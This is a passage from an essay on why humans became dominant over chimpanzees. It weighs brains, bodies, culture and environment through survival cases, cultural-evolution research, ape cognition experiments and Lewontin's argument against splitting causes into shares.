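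(Roughly) Daily's *If I only had a brain* quoted an earlier version of DeLong's essay in October 2025. That version concludes that our brains are good for thinking together. DeLong points out that Miller is an expert user of knives but could not make one from scratch. That is true of a steel knife, though she could presumably have broken a stone to get a sharp edge.

### What could kill her before hunger does

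Hunger would kill the engineer more slowly than most other dangers. Without water, an adult usually lives only a few days, and less in great heat. A wet forest has plenty of water, but if drinking it gives her diarrhoea, she may lose fluid faster than she can replace it. Knowing that boiling makes water safe would not help much until she had a fire and something to boil it in.

Cold can kill a naked person in a single night of rain and wind, long before the extra energy matters. An infected cut may take a week or two to kill her. Her general education is some help with both, since she knows about germs, shelter and keeping dry. But she would have to act on this knowledge on the first day, before she had made the tools she needed.

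### What can one person work out alone?

Claudio Tennie, who studies the origins of culture, calls a behaviour a "latent solution" if an individual can invent it alone, given suitable materials and a reason to try. Early stone knapping seems to be an example. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) had 28 participants work alone with stone-like materials and a puzzle that required a cutting tool. People worked out how to make flakes without instruction, and 25 of the 28 had known nothing of the techniques beforehand.

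This is encouraging for the engineer, but the researchers provided the right materials, which she would have to find. Like her, the participants already knew what a sharp edge was for, because they had used knives all their lives. The experiment therefore does not show that they would have thought of cutting if they had never seen it done.

The maker of a flake can also tell within seconds whether it cuts. Nardoo misled Burke and Wills, since it satisfied their hunger while it harmed them. The danger of bitter manioc, a root that many people in the tropics eat, is even harder to detect. It contains cyanide, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's point that amounts too small to taste can cause serious illness in the long run. Someone who skipped part of the washing and toasting to save work would notice no harm for a long time.

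Slow results are a major obstacle, even for a clever person. Suppose five steps in preparing a plant might each be necessary or useless, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible recipes. If a bad recipe takes three weeks to make her ill, trying them all would take 96 weeks. A clever person would start with the full recipe and leave out one step at a time, which takes six trials instead of 32. That would still take 18 weeks, because reasoning reduces the number of trials but doesn't shorten them. On the budget above, she has 41 days. She would also have to suspect the plant and discover all five steps before she could begin.

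Gloor lists features of an environment that reward intelligence, including regularity, variety, plentiful data and things that earlier effort has made useful. A forest is regular and varied, but a newcomer finds little data there that she can interpret quickly, and almost nothing in it was made with her needs in mind.

She could still discover a good deal from a day's trials, such as which wood burns, where water collects and how to set a simple snare. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* calls this "improvisational intelligence", the ability to produce new knowledge by exploring, experimenting and inferring. It also stresses how much foragers must know about plants, animals, weather and finding their way. Improvisation works best when mistakes show quickly and do little harm.

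### Castaways who lived

Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor, lived alone on an island in the Juan Fernández archipelago, off Chile, from 1704 to 1709. He had a musket, a hatchet, a knife, a cooking pot and bedding. Earlier sailors had left goats on the island, and no large predator lived there. When his gunpowder ran out, he chased the goats on foot, and as a tanner's son, he made clothes from their skins. He stayed healthy for more than four years, but other people had supplied the tools and the goats.

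The woman known as Juana Maria survived longer with less equipment. She belonged to the Nicoleño people of San Nicolas Island, off California, and stayed behind when a ship removed the others in 1835. In 1853 a hunting party found her in good health, wearing a dress of cormorant skins and feathers. She may have had a son with her for part of that time, but she seems to have been alone for years. Hers is the strongest evidence that one person can live in the wild without visitors or imported tools, though she had grown up on the island.

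Some shorter cases are closer to the engineer's. In 1971 Juliane Koepcke, aged 17, survived the break-up of an airliner over the Peruvian rainforest and walked for eleven days in a light dress with a bag of sweets. She had lived with her biologist parents at a research station in that forest. She knew to follow a stream until she reached people, which shortened her journey. She found almost nothing to eat and lived on her body's reserves.

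In 2023 four Indigenous children survived for 40 days in the Colombian Amazon after a plane crash killed their mother and the other adults. The eldest, aged 13, recognised edible fruit and looked after the others. They also had cassava flour from the plane and some of the food that soldiers dropped during the search.

None of these people was naked, ignorant of the place and alone all at once for long. That does not prove that nobody could survive under all three conditions, because the famous survivors are a selected group. A castaway who died would usually leave no story.

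The examples of failure are also selected. Favenc (1908), in *The Explorers of Australia and their life-work*, complained that Burke's expedition was more notorious than any other in Australia although it discovered very little. Australian Book Review contrasts Burke with John McDouall Stuart and Augustus Gregory, who had the bushcraft he lacked. Stuart crossed the continent and came back alive in 1862. Alfred Howitt's relief party managed well at Cooper's Creek, and Trojan Press' *Cooper's Creek* takes this as a sign that most of Burke's problems came from his own judgement. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, a philosophical article, calls stories like Burke's "motivational narratives", which fairly describes how Henrich uses them in his argument.

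This objection rules out estimating how often lost explorers die. It is weaker against the comparison between the explorers and the people who lived where the explorers starved, because that comparison is made within a single case. Stuart's and Howitt's expeditions don't show that newcomers can live off the land, because they brought enough food and animals and left before these ran out. Their better planning took intelligence, but a castaway can't use intelligence this way because the planning happens before the journey.

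### Which loss does the damage?

The castaway case takes away tools, companions, local knowledge and time to learn all at once. The real cases take away different combinations.

| Case | What they still had | Loss that did the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Burke and Wills | Guns, clothes, one another, about ten weeks at the creek | Local knowledge |
| Strain's party | Guns and many companions | Local knowledge, then a tool they could not replace |
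| Franklin's crews | Ships, tinned food, each other, several years | Unclear |
| Miller and Davis | A knife, a line, each other, general survival skills | Time to learn |
| Selkirk | Tools, goats and plenty of time | Companions, though he survived |
| Juana Maria | Local knowledge and time | Companions, though she survived |

King is the most useful comparison with Burke, because he had eaten the same nardoo and knew no more about it. He survived mainly because he reached the Yandruwandha in time and they were willing to feed him. These companions made up for the knowledge he lacked before he had learned much of it himself. Strain's men had plenty of companions, but none who knew the forest, and a larger group needed more food.

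Companions who know nothing about a place can still help when someone is ill. If the engineer is too sick to look for food on 20% of days, she goes without food on those days. With one companion who falls ill as often but independently, and who shares what they find, both are sick on only 4% of days. In 1965 six Tongan schoolboys drifted to the deserted island of ʻAta and lived there for over a year. When one of them broke a leg, the others set it and did his work until the leg healed. Alone, he would probably have died. The boys also had chickens, bananas and taro that earlier inhabitants had left behind.

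Tools seem to matter less than their prominence in the story suggests, at least for someone who knows the place. Juana Maria could replace hers, and Burke died despite having a gun. A good knife or pot helps someone who does not know the place a great deal, because it saves days that she could spend looking for food. The extra time helps most if she already has enough to eat while she learns.

The engineer would therefore be unlikely to survive long by inventing her own way of life in the forest. Her best plan would be to stay near clean running water, keep dry, eat only what she was fairly sure was safe and follow the stream downhill in search of people. If she were in her own body, she could expect anyone she met to see at once that she needed help. She might frighten people or be shot at if she were in the chimpanzee's body, but she could learn what to eat by watching the local chimpanzees,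 because she could digest most of the same food.

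## Why did humans become dominant and chimpanzees not?

A human mind in a human body often fails in an unfamiliar wilderness, yet people live almost everywhere on land. According to Boyd and colleagues, humans had reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago and nearly every habitat outside Antarctica by 5,000 years ago. Wild chimpanzees have never spread beyond tropical Africa. People must have reached the Arctic with the help of something that a castaway lacks or has no time to use.

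Hands, throwing and upright walking account for some of the difference between the species, but chimpanzees do much less than their bodies allow. Two well-known explanations attribute the rest to what people know how to do, but differ on where that knowledge comes from.

### Reasoning or inheritance

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker notes that almost every food except fruit is part of another organism, which has evolved some defence against being eaten, such as speed, armour or poison. Other predators overcome a new defence by evolving over many generations, but a person can think of a trap in an afternoon, too quickly for the prey to evolve a response. Pinker argues that our ancestors specialised in this kind of causal reasoning, along with language and cooperation between unrelated people, and that each of these makes the others more valuable.

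Pinker illustrates the idea with an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon. The hunters smoked the animal's burrow, sealed the exits where smoke came out and dug several holes without finding it. Then one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo. Pinker credits part of this to earlier generations and part to improvisation.

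Boyd, Richerson and Henrich agree that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success. In their view, people succeed because they learn from one another so well that knowledge builds up over generations, until it includes tools and practices that nobody could have invented alone. They call the way of life that depends on this cumulative culture the cultural niche.

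To test the rival view, Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being stranded on King William Island in November, when the average temperature is falling toward −25 °C or below. The castaway needs tailored clothes, but the best skins come from caribou killed in autumn. She needs a snow house and, since there are no trees, a stone lamp that burns seal fat through a moss wick. To get the fat, she must find a seal's breathing hole, wait beside it in the dark, perhaps for hours, and strike with a harpoon whose detachable head is tied to a line. She cannot wait that long without the clothes. Boyd and colleagues do not think anyone could work all this out alone.

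Pinker's account of reasoning seems to predict that she would get further than this, because he says people devise such methods "on the fly" and improve them within a lifetime. But she has nobody to talk to or cooperate with, so she lacks two of the three things his theory relies on. Her death would refute only the view that reasoning alone is enough. A stranded group is a fairer test of his theory, and Burke's party shared a language and still starved.

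### When does copying help?

Pinker's account includes learning from others. He points out that a person who teaches someone to fish still knows how to fish, so language lets people share a discovery while losing almost nothing themselves. But he doesn't think cultural evolution needs a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

Boyd and colleagues reply that a population does not become better adapted just because copying is easier than learning alone. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that knowing the right way to hunt brings in 10 units of food, and that working it out alone uses up 3. A person who works it out gains 7. A copier uses up nothing and gains 10 if the copied method still works, so copiers do better at first and become more common. But conditions change, and the more copiers there are, the more often people copy someone whose information is out of date.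 Copying stops spreading once copied methods work only 70% of the time, because copiers then gain 7 on average, the same as everyone gained when nobody copied.

Culture helps the whole population only if it also improves what there is to copy. People can bring this about by relying on their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copying when it is not. They can also start with the previous generation's bow and change it slightly. About half of all small random changes to a fairly good bow will improve it, whereas designing one from nothing is very hard. People can also copy the best hunter they know without understanding which feature of his bow makes it better.

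The keel of the West Greenland kayak developed through a mixture of thought and luck. Hunters there could not fire guns from their kayaks because the boats swung off course while they took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, like the rudder of a European ship. Neither worked well. Younger men made poor copies of the rudder and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to steady the boat. Others improved the design over the next fifty years. Reimer's reasoning fits Pinker's account, but he did not reason his way to the keel, and he could experiment with kayaks only because earlier generations had developed them.

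### Forty years without kayaks

The history of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland comes close to an experiment in which only culture changes. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the group had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance that keeps heat in. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful fish in the local streams.

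The Polar Inuit remembered the tools they had lost but could not make them. In about 1862, migrants from Baffin Island arrived with these tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

This is better evidence than the lost explorers provide, because these people were in a familiar environment. For about forty years they had human brains and bodies, a language, companions and a strong reason to reinvent the kayak, but they did not. The epidemic had also reduced their numbers, which may explain some of the decline, but not why nobody built a bow. Still, they survived with the clothing, sledges and hunting methods they had kept, so losing part of a culture is much less dangerous than arriving without one.

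The two theories also differ over whether people need to understand what they do. If individuals reason their way to good methods and then explain them, users should generally know why the methods work. Boyd and colleagues cite food taboos in Fiji that keep pregnant women from eating fish likely to contain toxins. The women follow the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them, which suggests that they inherited the taboos without an explanation. The taboos can protect the women even if they don't know why they work.

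Children copy in a way that would preserve such rules. If an adult taps a puzzle box before opening it, children tap it too, even when they can see that tapping does nothing. Chimpanzees mostly skip the tapping and get the reward sooner. Their approach is more sensible with a simple box, but copying every step would be safer when preparing bitter manioc, because leaving one out can slowly poison people.

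### One set of tests for children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. If human minds are simply more powerful, young children should outdo apes at everything. If children are born especially good at learning from others, they should outdo apes in social tasks first.

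Each did the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours altogether. The physical tasks included following a reward as it moved between cups, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to follow someone's gaze, understand hints about where a reward was, or solve a problem after watching someone else do it.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
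|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Physical tasks correct | About 68% | About 68% | About 59% |
| Social tasks correct | About 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, but the children were better at three tasks that required them to judge causes before acting, and the chimpanzees were better at using the stick and at adding quantities. The children did better than both kinds of ape in five of the six social tasks.

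The tie is weaker evidence about adults than it seems, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains had years of growth ahead. If human general intelligence matures slowly, children could tie with chimpanzees at that age and still end up far ahead as adults. Herrmann and colleagues also expect humans to pull ahead, but they attribute the lead to what children learn from others. The children had already been talking for about a year, so their social scores reflect some learning as well as innate ability.

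In *Mothers, Environment, and Ontogeny Affect Cognition*, Boesch (2020) objects to drawing conclusions about chimpanzees in general from captive ones. He mainly criticises the work of the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who studied seven young chimpanzees raised together without their mothers. These chimpanzees often failed to see that pulling a rope brings food only if the rope is attached to the food. Boesch asks what would happen to a chimpanzee forty metres up a tree if it could not tell whether a branch was attached to the trunk. Wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast choose stone hammers of a suitable weight just by looking at them, and they grow up watching their mothers crack nuts.

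Part of this objection applies to the sanctuary chimpanzees. Many sanctuary apes are orphans, whereas the children lived in families and had a parent in the room. The hints also came from a human, so only the children were reading their own species. Captivity could explain the whole result only if it damaged social skills far more than physical ones. That is possible, since Boesch lists poor communication and social responsiveness among the effects of growing up without a mother. But he also lists poor spatial learning, and the chimpanzees did as well as the children on the spatial tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that children have an early social advantage, but weak evidence of its size.

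Tool use depends on both individual reasoning and social abilities. In *The cognitive bases of human tool use*, Vaesen (2012) compared humans with other primates on nine capacities: hand-eye coordination, flexibility of the body map, causal reasoning, understanding what an object is for, self-control and planning, social learning, teaching, social intelligence and language. He found striking differences between humans and great apes in eight of them. Humans must therefore differ in at least two of the three capacities for individual reasoning and at least three of the four social ones, which counts against a single cause.

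Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, also reject a single cause, and conclude that human abilities are unusually strong in many areas and reinforce one another. They note that children use ready-made hooks and rakes by the age of two, but are no better than other skilled tool-using animals at inventing a tool until they are eight or nine. One test of invention is to bend a piece of wire into a hook, which a crow has done.

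### Gua and Viki

Some psychologists have tried the reverse experiment, giving a chimpanzee a human upbringing. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her with their ten-month-old son, Donald. They dressed, fed and cuddled the two in much the same way and tested them constantly.

Gua learned to eat with a spoon, drink from a cup and open doors. At first she responded to more spoken requests than Donald did, but he overtook her before the nine-month experiment ended. She never said a word, but Donald began to imitate the bark she gave when she saw food.

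Keith and Catherine Hayes tried for longer with Viki, a chimpanzee they adopted soon after her birth in 1947, who lived with them in Florida until she died at about seven. She copied household jobs such as dusting, used simple tools and could imitate many actions on request. When she sorted photographs into people and animals, she put her own among the people. The Hayeses also spent years teaching her to speak, at first by moving her lips with their fingers. She learned about four words, including "mama", "papa" and "cup", which she said in a hoarse whisper.

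Gua and Viki, two chimpanzees raised by people, picked up many human habits, but neither mastered a language, through which people learn most of what they cannot see. A chimpanzee's hands might explain why it does not sew, but they do not explain why it does not ask how sewing works. Its mouth does not fully explain this either, because it can make more speech sounds than Gua or Viki learned to use. Even Kanzi, a bonobo who could use symbol boards instead of speech, mostly used them to ask for things.

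Both apes had lost their mothers, and each grew up in a home designed for another species. Baumann raised a similar objection to Gloor, suggesting that humans benefit from culture partly because they design their tools for themselves. He thought chimpanzees might be powerful too in a world full of tools made for them. Gloor asked what it would mean to design a tool for a less able mind. He conceded that chimpanzee children get no free education, but believed they would not get very far even in a society devoted to producing capable chimpanzees. Kanzi's boards show that people can design tools for apes, but his progress with them fits Gloor's prediction so far.

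### Children without culture

Chollet says that a human brain does not develop a human mind without a human upbringing. In a passage that MIRI reprints, he writes that children raised in the wild from their earliest years effectively become animals and can no longer acquire language or human behaviour when they return. He takes this as evidence that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation.

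The evidence about such children is poor. Many stories of children raised by wolves are unreliable, and the better-documented cases involve neglect as well as isolation. Victor, a boy of about twelve captured in southern France around 1800, learned to understand some speech and read a few words, but hardly spoke. Genie, whose father kept her shut in a room in California until she was thirteen, learned many words after her rescue in 1970 but little grammar. Nobody knows whether either child had a disability from birth, and Genie also suffered hunger and beatings. These cases suggest that children need human company to develop normally, but they cannot show what a healthy child would be like without culture.

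Yudkowsky accepts that children need to grow up among people but rejects Chollet's conclusion. The part of the brain that handles vision does not develop properly without light, but the light does not contain instructions for building it. Light was always there, so genes could evolve to rely on it. Similarly, children have always grown up among people, so there was no selection for brains that could manage without them. The harm caused by isolation therefore doesn't show how much of human intelligence is stored in the surroundings.

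He adds that if children had often grown up in the dark, evolution might have found a substitute for light, such as a retina that sent made-up shapes to the brain. The retinas of many mammals do something a little like this, sending waves of activity to the brain before the eyes open.

Yudkowsky is right that Chollet's inference fails, but his comparison works better for language than for knowledge. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no common sign language when new schools brought them together in the late 1970s and 1980s, but they created one within a few years. Once they were together, their brains evidently supplied much of what a language needs. Pinker also argues that people can develop a language without a long-established community to teach it. But no group of children has created a kayak or a treatment for manioc in this way. Children need other people both to trigger the growth of language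 and to teach them facts about manioc that their genes don't contain.

### When did the gap open?

Vinding also argues from timing that the brain deserves less credit. He says early humans presumably had roughly the same potential as we do to learn mathematics and science, but had nobody to learn them from. The great leaps in understanding and technology therefore came through culture, between early humans and today's humans, rather than between chimpanzees and early humans.

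He thinks chimpanzees outdo people in some respects, including working memory. The usual evidence is that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu could remember the positions of numerals that appeared on a screen for a fraction of a second. This example is weak, because Ayumu had practised a great deal and later studies found that people could match him with enough practice, but the argument from timing doesn't depend on it.

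Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, also saw the gap between people's mental abilities and their use of them. He thought that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for people without science or written law, and concluded that a higher intelligence must have guided human evolution. Pinker answers that people reuse abilities that evolved for practical reasoning. We talk about a meeting moving from three o'clock to four as if it were an object, and Pinker thinks this habit of mind also lets us reason about abstract quantities. If so, people could have had the ability to do physics long before anyone developed it.

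As an example of human power long before science, Gloor says in his conversation with Baumann that early humans and their relatives drove large animals to extinction across several continents. Current research largely supports him, at least for our own species. A 2024 review by Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues concluded that people were the main cause of the large-animal extinctions of the past 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survive. The losses tend to follow the arrival of modern humans, and earlier climate changes had not caused comparable losses.

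Some researchers still give climate a larger role. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that the decline of large animals in North America tracked changes in temperature better than growth in human numbers. The human role is clearer in New Zealand, where people settled in about 1300 and the moa, giant flightless birds, died out within two centuries, without any great change in climate.

Extinctions are an uncertain measure of intelligence, however. Brown tree snakes, which reached Guam by accident in the 1940s, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Slow-breeding animals are also easy to exterminate. If hunters kill slightly more animals than births can replace, so that a population of 10,000 shrinks by 1% a year, about 100 are left after 460 years. The hunters might never notice the decline. Baumann makes the related objection that a species is not an agent with a plan.

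The hunters also had spears, fire and inherited knowledge of animals, so the extinctions cannot show how much was due to their brains and how much to their culture. They do show that humans were already much more powerful than chimpanzees when mammoths were disappearing. This counts against a claim by the writer David Chapman, quoted in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years and that the important technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. But our species is about 300,000 years old, and most of these extinctions fall within the last 50,000 years, so Vinding may still be right that the brain came long before most of its effects.

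The extinctions may also have changed the hunters. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes a hypothesis that the shrinking size of available prey during the ice ages favoured better technology, greater cognitive ability and more cooperation. If so, some of the growth in human ability was both a result and a cause of successful hunting.

### Is there a threshold for culture?

Gloor thinks culture brings its full benefits only above a certain level of intelligence, which humans reached and chimpanzees did not. The forum thread offers some informal support. If greater intelligence always brought dominance, chimpanzees should dominate leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them. A threshold would explain why only one species has become so dominant.

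A simple calculation shows how a small difference between minds could have this effect. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction f of the previous generation's knowledge and adds new knowledge equal to a fraction g of it, because people build inventions out of older ones. The stock of knowledge K then changes from one generation to the next as

K(next) = (f + g) × K

A species' knowledge grows if f, the fraction it keeps from one generation to the next, and g, the fraction it adds, sum to more than 1, and shrinks if they sum to less. Suppose each generation adds 5%. A species that keeps 94% of its knowledge loses 1% per generation, until it is left with what individuals can work out for themselves. A species that keeps 96% gains 1% per generation, and after 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, it has some 20,000 times as much knowledge as it started with, even though it remembers and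 copies only two percentage points more than the first species. Real knowledge is not a single quantity and would not grow so smoothly, but the example shows that a small difference in cognitive ability can produce an enormous gap in achievement.

*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* suggests another reason for a threshold. If the members of a species know too little, their behaviour is a poor guide to what works, so even a clever individual would gain little from copying them. But the article also finds that highly capable individuals have little need to copy, so social learning should be most common at a middle level of ability relative to what the environment demands. Humans fit this pattern only if their environment is very demanding, as King William Island is.

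Chimpanzees may also be closer to the threshold than researchers once believed. In 2011 Boyd and colleagues wrote that there were no convincing examples of other animals using social learning to build up complex behaviour that an individual could not learn alone. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported giving sanctuary chimpanzees in Zambia a box that released peanuts if they pulled out a drawer, held it open, put in a ball and closed it. For three months none of the 66 chimpanzees solved it. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to do it. This suggests that chimpanzees can learn from one another something they are unlikely to discover alone, though it falls well short of a culture that keeps improving.

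*The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that most of the abilities researchers once used to explain human culture, such as teaching and understanding other minds, also exist to some degree in other species. Humans have them to a greater degree because a foraging life that depended on shared knowledge favoured those who were best at passing it on. Culture and the brain would then have developed together, so it would be a mistake to ask which came first.

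### What was necessary, and what was enough?

Gua and Viki lived surrounded by human culture but could learn only a little of it, so a brain able to learn culture seems necessary. It is not sufficient, because the Polar Inuit had such brains and could not replace a bow. Pinker is probably right about what enables a human brain to use culture, since someone who could not understand causes or language would learn little from even the best teacher. Boyd and colleagues better explain how people came to live in the Arctic.

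The transplanted engineer has a human brain and has already learned a good deal from her culture. But she could not start a new culture in the forest, even if she lived for decades and had offspring. Her offspring would inherit the chimpanzee's genes and grow chimpanzee brains. They might pick up some of what she did by watching her, such as a better way to crack nuts, but the rest of her knowledge would be lost when she died.

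## Can success be divided between mind, body and environment?

The engineer would need both a human brain and a human culture to do most of what she did at home, but we can't tell from this how much each contributes. People often speak as if there were an answer. In 2017, Tobias Baumann, Lukas Gloor and Magnus Vinding argued about one such claim, that intelligence is humans' only advantage over lions.

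Baumann credited the advantage to weapons and other tools, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop. Without technology, he wrote, a single human rules the Earth no more than a single lion does. People today are powerful because billions of others, living and dead, built tools and passed on knowledge. The lion was unlucky because nobody had done this for it.

Gloor answered that a lion could not have used the tools anyway. In his view, tools increase the benefits of intelligence. Where tools are scarce, local experience matters more than general intelligence, so a lion would eat Einstein but perhaps not a local hunter who knows how to keep lions away. In a modern society, the same difference in intelligence can have enormous effects.

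A forest largely lacks some of the features that Gloor thinks make intelligence useful in an environment, such as plentiful data and things that earlier effort has made useful. He also thinks the problems should be difficult but not hopeless, and that a common "language", such as English or a programming language, should let people apply one insight in many places. There should also be a lot left to discover. In poker, for example, Gloor thought the best players had a smaller edge over average ones than five years earlier, because teaching websites had spread good strategy and the game was closer to being solved. The engineer's old office had nearly all of these features, with its standard parts, shared software and decades of tested designs.

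Vinding objected to contrasting cognitive abilities with tools, because he counts cognitive abilities as tools. He thinks it is "tools all the way down", since RNA is a tool that built DNA, which built brain structures. On this view, the brain is necessary for what people achieve but almost never sufficient. He compares a single measure of intelligence to a country's GDP, which is informative but depends on countless separate things.

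### Which disagreements are real?

Baumann and Gloor both suspected that they were arguing partly about words. One test is whether they would predict different outcomes. Baumann, Gloor and Vinding would presumably all expect a lion to kill an unarmed Einstein, but give Einstein a good chance if he had a rifle and some practice. Baumann would credit the people who made the rifle, Gloor would say that it made Einstein's mind count for more, and Vinding would call the mind and the rifle two tools. Because all three would expect the same outcomes, a fight between Einstein and a lion could not show which description is right.

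They do disagree about what lions could do with tools of their own. Gloor asked whether there could be a world full of lion-tailored tools in which lions made people's lives miserable. Baumann thought this was physically possible, at least for chimpanzees or elephants, but saw no reason why anyone would build such tools. Vinding suggested that lions with powerful armour might have killed many people. Armour is a favourable example because it protects an animal that does not understand it, whereas a lion could not use a map, even one designed for its body.

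Another disagreement is whether cognitive ability is one thing. Baumann accepts that a single measure of intelligence is meaningful for humans, but suspects that it reflects many mental modules that happen to go together. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who points out that most mental tasks need many modules at once. People who do well at one task would then tend to do well at others, even if the quality of each module varied independently. So a correlation between people's scores on different tests does not prove that a single ability lies behind them.

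Gloor and Vinding also appear to disagree about how much the mind contributes. Gloor calls general intelligence the most crucial factor in what people achieve, while Vinding thinks the brain's part in human power is quite modest. Both assume that we can compare the size of each factor's contribution, but whether we can depends on how the factors combine.

### Complements

Some factors are complements, meaning each is more useful when the other is present. For example, a pen and the ability to write are of little use without each other. Minds and bodies may be complements too. The scores below are invented to illustrate the idea and describe success in one setting.

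| | Chimpanzee body | Human body |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee mind | 1 | 1 |
| Human mind | 2 | 10 |

Replacing a chimpanzee's mind with a human one increases success by 1 in a chimpanzee's body and by 9 in a human body. Replacing a chimpanzee's body with a human one adds nothing if the mind is a chimpanzee's and 8 if it is human.

The gap between the chimpanzee and the human is 9. If we change the mind first, the mind adds 1 and the body then adds 8. If we change the body first, the body adds nothing and the mind then adds 9. The mind's share of the gap is therefore 11% or 100%, depending on the order. Starting from the human doesn't settle the shares either, because removing only the human mind lowers success by 9 and removing only the human body lowers it by 8. These losses add up to 17, nearly twice the gap.

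We could average the two orders using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The mind then gets (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 and the body gets (0 + 8) / 2 = 4. These add up to 9, but exchanging only the minds would produce a gain of either 1 or 9, depending on the body, rather than 5.

The setting is a third factor, so there are six possible orders instead of two. A change of setting can also turn an advantage into a handicap. During her first month in a forest, the engineer might be worse off in her human body than in the chimpanzee's, because she could reach less fruit and would have to sleep on the ground. It makes little sense to ask what share of human success the body accounts for in a place where it is a handicap.

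Some factors are substitutes rather than complements. Knowing how to make clothes is more useful to a naked human than to one with a coat of hair, and a sharp stone flake is more useful to an animal with small teeth. In these cases a better body adds less to what a human mind can already do, because the mind and the body solve the same problem.

### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) made the general argument about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays all the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say that so many inches of a man's height come from his genes and so many from his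 environment.

Scientists often try to avoid this difficulty by studying differences instead. They ask how much of the variation in height within a population goes with variation in genes, and how much with variation in the environment. This method, the analysis of variance, splits each person's height into parts:

difference from the average = effect of genes + effect of environment + interaction + remainder

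The "effect" of a set of genes is the average height of people who have those genes, minus the average height of the whole population. It therefore depends on who is in the population and how they live. Lewontin calls this a local analysis because it describes one population at one time and may not hold elsewhere.

The shares of variation in success attributed to mind and body depend on the mix of minds and bodies in the population. Suppose that three islands have different mixes, but a given mind in a given body gets the same invented score on each. The first island has equal numbers of all four combinations of mind and body. The variance of their scores, a measure of how widely they spread, is 14.25. The mind accounts for 44% of it, the body for 28% and the interaction between them for 28%. On the second island everyone has a human body but half have chimpanzee minds, so the mind accounts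 for all the variation. The body accounts for all of it on the third island, where everyone has a human mind but half have chimpanzee bodies.

The variance on the second island is 20.25, which is higher than on the first, even though bodies there don't differ. Lewontin also warned that making people alike in one respect can increase the total variation. The variation due to one cause is therefore not necessarily the amount that would disappear if everyone were alike in that respect, though people sometimes assume it is.

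Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction instead, which is a table of the results for every combination of genes and environment. Such tables are rare. One experiment measured how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. A few types did badly at all three, but most responded differently to temperature, so the best type at one temperature was often not the best at another. He thought nobody could make such a table for complex human traits, because we cannot test the same genes in a variety of environments. The transplant case has the same problem, since we cannot test the same mind in a variety of bodies.

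### What do differences between people show?

Gloor supports his claim about general intelligence partly by saying that something must explain why some people achieve more than others. He mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work was far beyond an average person's ability. Chollet uses differences between people to argue the opposite. He says that if the brain were the defining factor, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world.

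The computer scientist Boaz Barak partly agrees with Chollet, because the people who have shaped history typically did not do so by intelligence alone. He cites William James Sidis, a child prodigy who ended up living in obscurity, as a counterexample to the power of intelligence. Vinding doubts that von Neumann would have ruled the world well, because von Neumann was reportedly eager to start dropping bombs immediately.

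If Lewontin is right, we can't learn much about the gap between species from either Gloor's inference or Chollet's. People have similar bodies, and most of the people we compare have access to much the same tools. Differences in cognitive ability might explain a lot of the variation among them, just as they explain all of it on the second island, but that wouldn't show what the same ability could achieve in a chimpanzee's body. The careers of prodigies also can't show how much a very different brain could do. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model with slightly different ornaments, and argues that the range among people sets no limit on other kinds of mind.

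Even if one factor explains all of a difference now, changing another could still reduce it. Lewontin gives the example of inherited disorders of metabolism, which doctors can often treat by changing the patient's environment. In phenylketonuria, a special diet from soon after birth prevents most of the brain damage that the faulty gene would otherwise cause. Similarly, even if minds explained the whole difference between how well people and chimpanzees do in today's houses, chimpanzees might do much better in houses that people had designed for them.

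### When do shares make sense?

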